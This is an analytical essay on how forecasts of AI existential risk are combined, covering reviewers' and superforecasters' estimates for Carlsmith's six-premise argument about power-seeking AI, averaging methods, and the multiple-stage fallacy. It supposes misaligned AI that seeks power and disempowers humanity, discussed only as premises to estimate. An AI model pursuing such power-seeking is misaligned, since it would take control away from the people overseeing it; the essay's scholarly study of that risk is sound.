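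Many totals are low because a high answer at one stage can't make up for a low answer at another. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If four answers are 60% and the fifth is 10%, the total is 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% can't raise it.

The finding that most worlds have a risk under 3% is fairly sensitive to the choice of data. When Bates used only answers from self-described experts, or adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, the share of worlds below 3% fell from about half to between 35% and 40%. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers at each stage raised the best estimate from 1.6% to about 7%.

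Picking each answer separately also removes any connection between the stages. Imagine a survey of two people, where one gives 10% at all six stages and the other gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, nearly every simulated set combines 10% at some stages with 99% at others, so the average falls to 2.6%. Neither person gave such a mixture of answers.

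Bates accepts that the method is very sensitive to correlations but judges those in the survey too small to overturn the result. A reader suggested multiplying each person's own six answers together and comparing these products with ones that mix different people's answers. The mean was 17.3% without mixing and 9.65% with it. Some of this gap may come from people who skipped questions. If the rest comes from people who are consistently optimistic or pessimistic, mixing their answers lowered the average risk estimate by almost half.

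It is also unclear what "a world where the risk is under 3%" means here. One person might give a 50% chance of doom because they think the outcome depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another might think alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% chance of doom, or very hard, with a 99% chance. Both would write 50% in the survey, but only the second thinks we might be in a world where the risk is under 3%. The spread of survey answers measures how much people disagree, which may be quite different from how uncertain each of them is.

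### Which average to use for a decision

The 1.6% comes from a *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75% chance has odds of 3. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product, and converting that back into a probability gives the 1.6%. This method gives a lot of weight to extreme values, so a total of 0.01% pulls the answer down much further than a total of 1%, though both are close to zero.

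Several readers objected that someone making a decision needs the ordinary mean. In the two-worlds example the risk is either 72.9% or 0.1%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 4.9%. Someone who took 4.9% as the right probability would be willing to sell, for 10p, a ticket that pays £1 if all three stages happen. The seller would pay out an average of 36.5p per ticket, because there is a 50% chance that the world is the hard one, where the buyer usually wins.

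The median would be no better. Raising the chance that alignment is hard from 49% to 51% moves the median risk from 0.1% to 72.9%. The mean rises only from 35.8% to 37.2%, which seems about right for such a small change of opinion.

The distribution that Bates reports contradicts the 1.6% estimate. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, that alone adds at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, which is already more than 1.6%.

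The essay compares the 1.6% with 18.7%, the product of the average answers, and attributes the difference to taking uncertainty into account. But those averages were geometric means of odds, which came out high because many people gave answers close to 100% at individual stages. The ordinary averages multiply to 9.74%. The mean of the simulated totals is 9.65%, almost the same, as expected when the simulation draws each stage independently. So the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% is due to the choice of average, first for the stages and then for the totals, and not to uncertainty lowering the chance of a catastrophe.

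Bates replied that a geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts from different people, which some forecasting research supports, but that this doesn't support the claim about low-risk and high-risk worlds. If the simulated totals describe worlds we might be living in, then under the rules of probability we have to weight each total by its probability and add them up, which gives the ordinary mean.

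The second and better reply is that any single average, including the 1.6%, throws away information that a decision-maker could use. A funder might want one plan if the risk is low and a very different plan if it is high, and a plan designed for the average might suit neither case.

The funder can use this information only if it can find out which world it is in. Bates compares the problem to buying a house that may have faulty wiring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a bad electrician did the work, in which case the house has a 50% chance of burning down this year. Otherwise the chance is 1%, so the overall risk is 10.8%. A fire would cost you £200,000, while rewiring the house would cost £10,000 and remove the risk.

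If you have to decide today, only the 10.8% matters. The expected loss is £21,600, so rewiring is worthwhile, as it would be if every house had a risk of exactly 10.8%. Using the geometric mean of the odds would put the risk at about 2.5% and the expected loss at only £5,000, and you would wrongly leave the wiring alone.

The difference between the two electricians also matters if you can find out which one did the wiring. You would rewire only if it was the bad one, since the expected loss in a good house is £2,000. Four times out of five you would save the £10,000 for rewiring and accept the £2,000 expected loss, so learning the electrician's name is worth up to £6,400. If every house on the street had the same 10.8% risk, learning the name would be worth nothing.

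## Multiplied, direct and pooled estimates compared

Ben Garfinkel's probabilities for the six stages of Carlsmith's chain multiply to 0.4%. This surprised him, and he wrote in a comment under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he would have guessed a couple of percent. He thought the number of stages might have lowered his result somewhat, even if a catastrophe does require every one of them.

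Most of the other reviewers gave no separate guess to compare with the product of their probabilities. Nine of the twelve assigned a probability to every premise, and eight of those nine gave an overall estimate within a percentage point of the product, presumably because they calculated it by multiplying.

Kokotajlo is the exception, with a product of 44% and an overall estimate of 65%. The gap may partly reflect catastrophes that don't follow Carlsmith's path, but his worry about the multiple-stage fallacy suggests that he also thought his stage numbers were too low. If he kept his 77% for timelines, the other five stages would have to rise to an average of about 97% for the product to reach 65%.

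Soares thought his own 77% was a bit low for both reasons. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he wrote that he had estimated the stages quickly, without properly allowing for the fallacy, and that some catastrophes would not fit his three premises. Eli Lifland kept the two issues apart, which makes his estimates much easier to interpret than a single overall number. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he put the six-premise path at 30% and existential catastrophe from AI by any path at 35–40%.

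### The superforecasters' estimates

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review Carlsmith's report. In September 2022, 21 of them, working alone, estimated the probabilities of his six premises. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could question each other's views and revise their answers, and other superforecasters added their own estimates. The final round was in May 2023.

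| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median of 21 working alone | Final median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the numbers above** | **5.1%** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** |
| **Stated probability of all six** | **5%** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

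The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their final medians for those premises multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. So they expected the world to build dangerous AI and to find it hard to align, but they also expected people to stay in control.

Individual forecasters disagreed far more than the medians suggest. Two of them were certain that alignment would be difficult in Carlsmith's sense, but one then put the probability of high-impact failures at 100% and the other at 0.001%.

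Between the rounds, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median of the stated totals rose from 0.3% to 1% (last two rows of the table). Whether the group seems to have become much less worried or much more worried therefore depends on which measure is used.

The survey asked the superforecasters whether their product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. We can also compare the numbers they submitted in the first round. Thirteen of the 21 stated totals equal the forecaster's own product, give or take rounding. Three are higher:

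- One forecaster's stages multiply to 0.007%, but the stated total is 5%, about 700 times as much.
- Another's multiply to 0.4%, and the stated total is 15%.
- A third went from 2.8% to 5%.

One forecaster's estimate moved in the opposite direction, from 16% to 12%. Three gave no single number (one wrote "20% or around 0%"), and the last answered twice, once for each of two definitions of strategic awareness, so the averaged answers can't be checked this way.

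Most of the stated totals are therefore not direct estimates. The four people whose totals differed from the product of their stages mostly gave higher numbers, as Yudkowsky would expect, but four is too few to draw a conclusion from. The differences also hardly affected the median. Among the eighteen forecasters who stated a total, the median is about 0.2% if we multiply their stages and 0.25% if we use their stated totals.

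### Why medians don't multiply

The gap between 0.9% and 0.3% in the first round comes almost entirely from the arithmetic of medians. Suppose three people estimate two stages. Anna gives 10% and 90%, Ben gives 90% and 10%, and Carol gives 90% to both. The median is 90% at each stage, so the medians multiply to 81%. But their individual products are 9%, 9% and 81%, which have a median of 9%.

The error can also go the other way. If Carol gives 10% to both stages instead, the medians multiply to 1%, while the median product is still 9%. Everyone is consistent in both versions, and the mismatch arises because the median answer at one stage comes from a different person than the median answer at another.

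This probably explains much of why the final medians multiply to 0.2% while the median total was 1%, a gap in the opposite direction from the first round's. Some forecasters may also have raised their totals above their own products after discussing them. Differences in definitions or deadlines can't explain this gap, because the six premises and the total describe the same path by the same date.

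### The same group's other answers

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters questions that didn't use Carlsmith's premises. Their final median forecasts were a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that loss of control of AGI would drive humanity to extinction or drastically curtail its future by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%.

The 2.4% estimate is more than double the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's path, but the two are compatible. The 1% covers only catastrophes by 2070, while the 2.4% covers those by 2200. The 2.4% also includes any sufficiently bad loss of control, even if one of Carlsmith's premises is false.

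Definitions matter more when we compare the risk *given* that the technology arrives. Dividing 1% by the 80% chance of APS systems gives 1.25%, far below 6%. But AGI has a stricter definition, and the superforecasters thought it only half as likely by 2070. If all the danger comes from worlds with AGI, we should divide by 40% instead, which gives 2.5%. The longer deadline and the wider range of catastrophes then need to explain only the gap between 2.5% and 6%.

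Even the 2.4% understates the group's estimated risk by 2200, because it leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070. The group's median probability of AGI by 2100 was 60%. If AGI arriving between 2070 and 2100 were equally dangerous, it would add 1.2 percentage points.

The deadline may matter especially for superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a project in which people worried about AI debated sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups disagreed less about the risk over longer horizons, so comparing two people's estimates for 2070 can overstate how much they disagree about what will eventually happen.

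The choice of forecasters can change the estimate more than any of this. Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose members have strong records and include some superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI arrives by 2070. The group attributed about four-fifths of its estimated AI risk to AI takeover, which suggests roughly 30% for takeover alone, compared with 6% from Good Judgment's forecasters. Most of Samotsvety's members had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report. The group also had more ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, so neither group is a neutral sample of good forecasters.

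Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, their record on questions decades away was less proven, and he already knew that many thoughtful people gave lower numbers than he did. But he accepted that their lower numbers had to make him somewhat less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried.

### Nine reviewers, five answers

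Someone who wants a single number from Carlsmith's earlier reviewers has to choose how to combine them. The nine with complete answers are Kokotajlo, Lifland, Levinstein, Nanda, Tarsney, the anonymous software engineer, Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Thorstad. Here are five ways to pool their stage probabilities:

| Rule | All nine | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each person's stages, then take the mean | 11.2% | 12.6% |
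| Take the median at each stage, then multiply | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Take the mean at each stage, then multiply | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Multiply each person's stages, then take the median | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Multiply each person's stages, then take the geometric mean | 1.2% | 4.7% |

The highest answer is nine times the lowest, although all five use the same 54 numbers.

The median of the reviewers' products is Tarsney's 3.5%, with four reviewers above him and four below. It is much lower than the 9.6% obtained by multiplying the stage medians, because one low answer is enough to greatly lower a reviewer's product. The software engineer was above the median on timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, but gave high-impact failures only 10% and had a product of 2.3%. Tarsney was below the median at four stages and matched it at the others.

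Replacing the stage medians with means lowers their product from 9.6% to 5.6%. A few very low answers, such as Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty, pull the mean below the median at five of the six stages.

The 5.6% and the 11.2% both use ordinary means, but take them at different points. Write pᵢⱼ for reviewer j's probability at stage i. Then

Mean of products = (1/9) Σⱼ (p₁ⱼ × p₂ⱼ × … × p₆ⱼ)

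Product of means = [(1/9) Σⱼ p₁ⱼ] × [(1/9) Σⱼ p₂ⱼ] × … × [(1/9) Σⱼ p₆ⱼ]

Multiplying out the second formula gives the average of 9⁶, or 531,441, chains. One chain, for example, takes its timelines from Kokotajlo, its incentives from Thorstad and its alignment difficulty from Nanda. Only nine chains take all six estimates from the same reviewer. Mixing reviewers' estimates halves the answer because reviewers who are pessimistic at one stage tend to be pessimistic at others, which is the covariance from the previous section.

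We can pool stage by stage without losing this, but we have to change the reviewers' weights. All nine start with equal weight. After each stage, we multiply each reviewer's weight by the probability they gave that stage, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%.

| Stage | Median | Mean | Mean with changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Incentives | 80% | 67% | 64% |
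| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| High-impact failures | 63% | 58% | 66% |
| Disempowerment | 50% | 53% | 74% |
| Catastrophe | 90% | 84% | 94% |
| **Product** | **9.6%** | **5.6%** | **11.2%** |

The pooled probability of disempowerment, given the first four premises, changes the most, rising from 53% to 74%. Kokotajlo gave those four premises a 47% chance of all coming true, while Thorstad gave them less than 0.005%. If all four come true, Kokotajlo's forecast has proved far better, so his weight rises from 11% to 32% and Thorstad's falls almost to zero. Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives exactly the mean of the nine products.

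### The pull of very small numbers

The geometric mean is the only rule in the table that gives the same answer whether we average first or multiply first. Using odds instead of probabilities, as Bates did, raises the result only from 1.2% to 1.3%.

Thorstad's total of about one in five million lowers the geometric mean from 4.7% to 1.2%. If he had put alignment difficulty at 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.7%, and no other number in that column would have visibly changed. Yet the questionnaire Aschenbrenner filled in asked for only "a loose sense" of how likely each claim was, and few people could say what would make them choose 0.001% over 0.1%.

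One superforecaster's entry for disempowerment is 0.0%, perhaps after rounding. If it is exactly zero, the group's geometric mean is also zero, regardless of the other estimates.

Still, the geometric mean of odds has a good record on ordinary forecasting questions. It beat both the mean and the median when 1,300 people forecast 69 geopolitical questions. It also narrowly beat the mean on about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, with an average Brier score of 0.116 compared with 0.122. The Brier score measures the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better.

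An extreme forecast on such questions often means that the forecaster knows something others don't. If most people give a new law a 10% chance of passing and a well-informed official says 0.1%, the official should have a large effect on the pooled number. The geometric mean allows that, while the ordinary mean barely distinguishes 0.1% from 0.01%. Thorstad, by contrast, was sceptical of an argument that the other reviewers had also read, and there are no past AI takeovers to score his forecast against.

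The geometric mean of odds also has a theoretical advantage. If everyone agrees on how strongly new evidence favours a catastrophe, it gives the same result whether we update the estimates before or after pooling them. The ordinary mean with fixed weights doesn't have this property. But fixed weights are a mistake if we think one forecaster is right and the evidence helps to show which. If the evidence also changes the weights, as in the table above, the ordinary mean gives the same result in either order.

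No method of averaging forecasts can work without an assumption about what the forecasters know. Suppose someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the king wins. The first player looks at her card and says the third player has a 50% chance of winning. The second player looks at his own card and says the same. Neither of them can be holding the king, so the third player's chance of winning is 100%, but any average of the two forecasts is 50%.

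Carlsmith's reviewers had all read the same report, so nine similar estimates from them would be much weaker evidence than nine from people who had studied different things.

### Choosing a rule

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of ways to estimate existential risks, finds no single best method, though some suit particular purposes better. It recommends wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see what the others said and then answer again. Good Judgment's project used a similar process. Discussion can expose a misread question or a forgotten condition, which a formula applied to the estimates afterwards cannot do.

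The best way to pool estimates also depends on their purpose. A funder deciding how much to spend on AI safety should usually take the mean of the totals, for the reasons Bates's critics gave. The mean treats each reviewer's estimates as one complete view and gives each view the same chance of being right. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one expert says 10% and another says 1%. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%.

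The mean depends heavily on who was invited. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for 73% of the sum of the nine reviewers' estimates, and without them the mean falls from 11.2% to 3.9%. Requiring complete answers also excludes Soares. If we use the overall estimates of all twelve reviewers and count Soares's as 77%, the mean is about 17%. A funder who trusts some reviewers more than others should give those reviewers more weight, and choose the weights before looking at the results.

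A journalist reporting what a typical reviewer thought should use the median of the totals, preferably with the range. Extreme answers can't distort the median, but for the same reason it's a poor guide to spending. The first-round superforecasters' stated totals had a median of 0.25% but a mean of 2.6%, because a few people put the risk at 5% or more.

Stage medians are useful for finding where a group disagrees with someone else. For example, the superforecasters' median for disempowerment was 5%, while Carlsmith's estimate was 40%. But it's hard to think of a good reason to multiply the medians, since the product is neither a typical forecaster's estimate nor a probability to bet on, and it can be too high or too low.

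Multiplying the mean estimates for each stage makes more sense when different specialists estimate different stages. Chip engineers might forecast timelines, for example, while security experts forecast disempowerment. Nobody then has a complete chain of estimates that averaging by stage would break up. The security experts would still have to imagine a world in which the earlier premises had come true, and the organiser would have to make sure that they all imagined the same one.

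Sometimes it's better not to pool the probabilities. Suppose one expert puts the chance that an institution fails at 10% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The mean probability is about 5%, which suggests the institution will last 20 years. But the first expert expects it to last 10 years and the second expects 1,000. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected lifetime is the average, 505 years. The same would be true of a yearly risk of AI catastrophe. Someone deciding how much to invest in the distant future should work out the consequences of each expert's view separately, then average them.

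## Whether more stages make an event look too unlikely

Kokotajlo and Soares both thought that multiplying their own stage probabilities gave too low an answer, partly because of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's first example of the fallacy was not about AI.

### Six stages of doom

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver's article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, lists the stages: a free-for-all among the candidates, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

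By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's estimates gave him a 50% chance at each of the last two, and so a 25% chance of the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, put it at about 75%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August 2015, but he objects to using 50% for each of the last two stages once Trump had passed the first four. Silver had probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a candidate who had been winning for months.

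Correcting only the last two stages still leaves the forecast too low. If we keep the first four at 50% each and give the last two the markets' combined 75%, the total is only 4.7%. Silver later wrote, in a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), that 2% or 5% had been too low but 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach that range, the first four stages would have to average 60% to 67%. Silver may have conditioned badly in those stages too, or he may just have underestimated Trump's chances. His own explanation, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, was that the early forecasts weren't based on a statistical model. He raised his estimate before anyone voted, and Morris (2016) puts it at 12% or 13% in early January.

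### How a list of stages can mislead

Yudkowsky makes three charges against estimates of this kind:

- **Poor conditioning.** People multiply probabilities that don't assume the earlier stages have happened. Even people who know the rule find it hard to update far enough on a success they have only imagined.
- **Ignored routes.** The outcome may not need every stage on the list. Trump collected so many delegates that there was no fight at the party convention, so he never had to win Silver's endgame.
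- **Middling numbers.** People avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. A sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages.

Conditioning poorly on earlier stages distorts an estimate most when the stages share a common factor, and a chain gives only a lower bound because it ignores other routes to the event. Choosing middling probabilities is a separate problem, because it can make an estimate badly wrong even if the analyst has found every route and the stages are independent.

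Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and an analyst splits it into equally likely steps. The second column of the table gives the probability each step needs for the total to stay at 90%. The remaining columns give the total if the analyst enters 95% or 80% at every step instead.

| Steps | Needed at each step | Total with 95% at each | Total with 80% at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 80% |
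| 3 | 96.5% | 86% | 51% |
| 6 | 98.3% | 74% | 26% |
| 12 | 99.1% | 54% | 7% |
| 24 | 99.6% | 29% | 0.5% |

With 24 steps, a probability of 95% at each gives a total of 29%, although 95% sounds confident and is only 4.6 points below the right number, 99.6%. Few people would write 99.6% twenty-four times in a row. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are most at risk of this error, because they know that events people call 90% likely often happen less than nine times in ten. They lower their estimate at every step, and the total implies far more confidence that the event won't happen than they would have expressed if asked about it directly.

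The error can also make AI look too dangerous. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone who reasons that humanity must survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Knowing nothing about 2093, this person puts the chance of survival at 99% for that year and for every other. Multiplying these gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% risk, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

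### In defence of multiplying

One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether the fallacy is splitting an event into stages or only the mistakes people make when they do it. It can only be the mistakes, because the chain rule is an identity. Calling an estimate a "multiple-stage fallacy" because it has many stages doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. A critic has to find a probability that isn't conditional on the earlier stages, a route to the event that the chain omits, or a probability that is too low, such as 80% for a step that should get 99%.

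Yudkowsky goes further and recommends never reasoning in this way. Besides Silver's forecast, he attacked the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors revive someone whose body was frozen at death. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied to each point. His probabilities were conditional, as a footnote to the original post had explained. For example, he estimated the chance that his cryonics company would go bankrupt assuming that society had not collapsed first. He had looked for other routes to success and found none that mattered. The main alternative to scanning the brain and running it on a computer was physically reviving the frozen body, and he put the chance of that below 0.1%. He admitted that his first version had so many categories of "other"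 problems that they alone made failure 75% likely, and said he had since fixed this. He also said he was not a motivated sceptic, because he wanted cryonics to work and had chosen a probability above which he would sign up before he built the model.

Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine three surprising things happening and then judge a fourth as if you had really seen them, though he had tried. For instance, he thought it unlikely that running his mind on a computer would be too expensive, because a world that reached that stage would almost certainly have cheap and powerful computers. But a reader of Yudkowsky's post found a less obvious connection. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen well and stay frozen. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make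 several of the later steps more likely.

Kaufman's best evidence is that businesses use the method all the time. To predict how many website visitors will become customers, a company estimates the share who click on a product, then the share of those who start an order, then the share of those who pay. Kaufman says these estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate directly. But unlike someone estimating AI risk, a company can count how many people reached each step and how many went on, so it gets conditional probabilities without having to imagine anything.

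Skilled forecasters may also split questions into stages. In a discussion of Kaufman's estimate, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters did this "all the time" and that nobody thought it inaccurate. This is one person's memory, mostly of questions that were resolved within a year or so. It still counts against rejecting the method entirely, since forecasters who track their accuracy would have some reason to drop a method that reliably failed.

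Carlsmith's point that a direct forecast can hide requirements also counts in favour of stages, because people give middling numbers in direct forecasts too. A person with no idea whether AI will take over may say 50%, which is far too high if a takeover needs six things to happen and most are unlikely. Forecasting an unlikely event directly therefore changes the direction of the bias, from too low to too high, rather than removing it.

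### What the experiments found

Psychologists have studied how people judge events with several parts, though mostly with marbles, cars and causes of death. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people a choice of two bets. One paid out if a single marble drawn from a bag that was half red was red. The other paid out if seven draws in a row were red, from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble put back before the next draw. The first bet had a 50% chance of winning and the second had a 48% chance, but most people chose the second. They seem to have started from the 90% and not adjusted down far enough.

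This result favours multiplying, because people who know the probability of every stage but guess the total by feel will probably guess too high. But Bar-Hillel gave participants the correct stage probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether people estimate those well themselves. She also found the opposite error when one success in many tries was enough. People preferred the single 50% draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. By analogy, someone who thinks of seven unlikely routes to an AI catastrophe may underestimate the chance that at least one happens.

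In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people account for possibilities that a list leaves out. They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system, and asked how often each would be the cause. The last branch was "all other problems", and people gave it about 8%. Another group saw the diagram with three of the main branches removed. Going by the first group's answers, "all other problems" should have received about 47%, but it got only 14%. Car mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

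Both sides can cite this in their favor. As Yudkowsky says, someone who looks at a six-stage chain will probably give too little thought to catastrophes that don't follow it. But someone who estimates the probability of an AI takeover directly will probably give too little thought to obstacles that nobody has pointed out, as Carlsmith says.

The result that best supports Yudkowsky comes from *Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who found that students judged a category of death more likely when it was split into parts. They asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged the components separately, giving 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes also rose, from 32% as a single category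 to 53% in parts. More than nine in ten deaths are actually natural, so splitting the categories made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

Every stage in an AI chain is also a place where the path to catastrophe can end. An analyst who goes through six stages therefore considers six separate ways to stay safe but only one path to catastrophe. Tversky and Koehler's theory would lead us to expect this analyst to overestimate the chance of safety, and an analyst who lists six ways for AI to kill everyone to overestimate the chance of catastrophe, but they didn't test chains of conditional probabilities.

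MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether splitting a problem makes people's answers more accurate. They had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by multiplying estimates of their parts. Splitting helped when the quantity was extreme and people had little idea of its size, but otherwise it often made the answers worse. In two earlier studies that they reanalysed, splitting had similarly improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers but not on six others.

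Splitting may not make an estimate of AI risk more accurate, even though it helps with other uncertain quantities. It helps in estimating the number of piano tuners in Chicago because the estimator knows some of the parts, such as the city's population, much better than the total. But the probability of misalignment may be no easier to estimate than the probability of catastrophe.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

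Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They were estimating the arrival stage, not the risk of catastrophe, but the risk from AI of that kind by 2043 can't be higher than the probability that it arrives by then. The contest's judges put the probability of arrival by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

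To count as transformative AGI, an AI had to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour. An AI as clever as a person but much more expensive would not count, even if it was dangerous.

| Step | Probability given the earlier ones | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
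| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Huge growth in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the fallacy and wrote that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". They denied two of the charges, arguing that their steps were general enough to cover many routes to AGI and that they had conditioned their probabilities, which raised some and lowered others. A world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours does, but it would also be more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it.

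"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives less attention to middling probabilities. One of its principles for forecasting technology is to avoid extreme confidence without a very good reason, such as a law of physics, and its ten probabilities range from 16% to 95%. Although each estimate follows that principle, multiplying them gives 99.6% confidence that transformative AGI will not arrive by 2043. Ten steps of 58% each would give the same result. Ten steps of 79% would give about a 10% chance that it arrives by then, and ten of 93% would give about even odds.

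The list is also lopsided, because half of its steps are events that could derail progress and none are events that could rescue it, such as an international race to build AGI, or an expensive AGI that makes the scientific breakthroughs needed for a cheap one. One critic suggested adding three such events at 5% each. If any one of them would be enough, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%, and even 1% each would bring it to 3.3%. These figures are probably too high, since one such event would not be enough to rescue a world that is thirty years behind schedule. Sanders replied that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

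More than three years later, we can check some of the steps. None is complete in the full sense, because no AI can yet do nearly all human work, but two of the lowest numbers look much too pessimistic:

- **Learning.** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that AGI might need 20 or 30 years of practice, as people do, so that even with the right algorithms by 2043 there might be no AI chemists or lawyers until 2073. For work on a computer, developers have avoided this by training models on vast amounts of text and letting many copies practise in parallel, which takes months.
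- **Cost.** They estimated that an AGI running on the hardware of 2023 might cost $1 million an hour, based on how much computation they thought a human brain does. Nobody knows what a complete AGI will cost, but AI that does professional programming costs nowhere near that much.
- **Chips and power.** According to Epoch AI, a research group whose data 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites, the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. That is more than a threefold increase each year, though part of it comes from better chips and not from making more of them.
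- **Robots.** Cheap robots that can do most physical jobs don't exist yet.
- **Derailments.** No regulation, war, pandemic or depression has stopped progress so far, but there are sixteen years to go. If the danger were spread evenly over the whole period, the chance of avoiding all five derailments would have risen only from 38% to 45%.

If we count the learning and cost stages as passed, we divide 0.4% by 40% and then by 16%, which gives 6.2%. If we also count the algorithms stage as passed, the probability is 10.4%.

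Silver's forecast was in this position after four stages. Suppose that by 2030 AI can do any kind of thinking that people can, for less than $25 an hour. The original numbers would still give only a 10% chance that it could do nearly all human work by 2043, which is hard to believe when it would have thirteen years to help design robots and chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can partly defend their numbers because they expected the early steps to happen late, if at all, leaving little time for the rest. But then anyone who sees those steps happen early has to raise the probabilities of the later steps as well as cross off the ones that are done.

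### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, used a shorter chain in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had not:

- People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
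- More sophisticated alignment methods work (70%).
- AIs cause frightening near misses, and people shut them down in time (60%).
- The AI isn't able to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He adds a separate risk of about 8% from people misusing AI. He doesn't find 2.6% reassuring and compares it to letting a ten-year-old drive the car.

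He also anticipated the charge. He granted that people can make almost anything look improbable by using enough stages and being falsely modest about each, but pointed out that people who don't multiply make the opposite error. He had conditioned on the earlier failures, and he thought his case differed from Silver's because once Trump had passed three stages he would very likely pass the others, whereas a misaligned AI that had given no warning still might not be able to kill everyone.

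Harms replied that people can say they have conditioned their estimates without actually doing so. Bentham's Bulldog expects sophisticated alignment methods to work partly because developers can shape an AI's drives with reinforcement learning, in which they reward the behaviour they want. But we only reach that step if ordinary training, which already includes reinforcement learning, has failed, so the same evidence has lowered the risk estimate twice.

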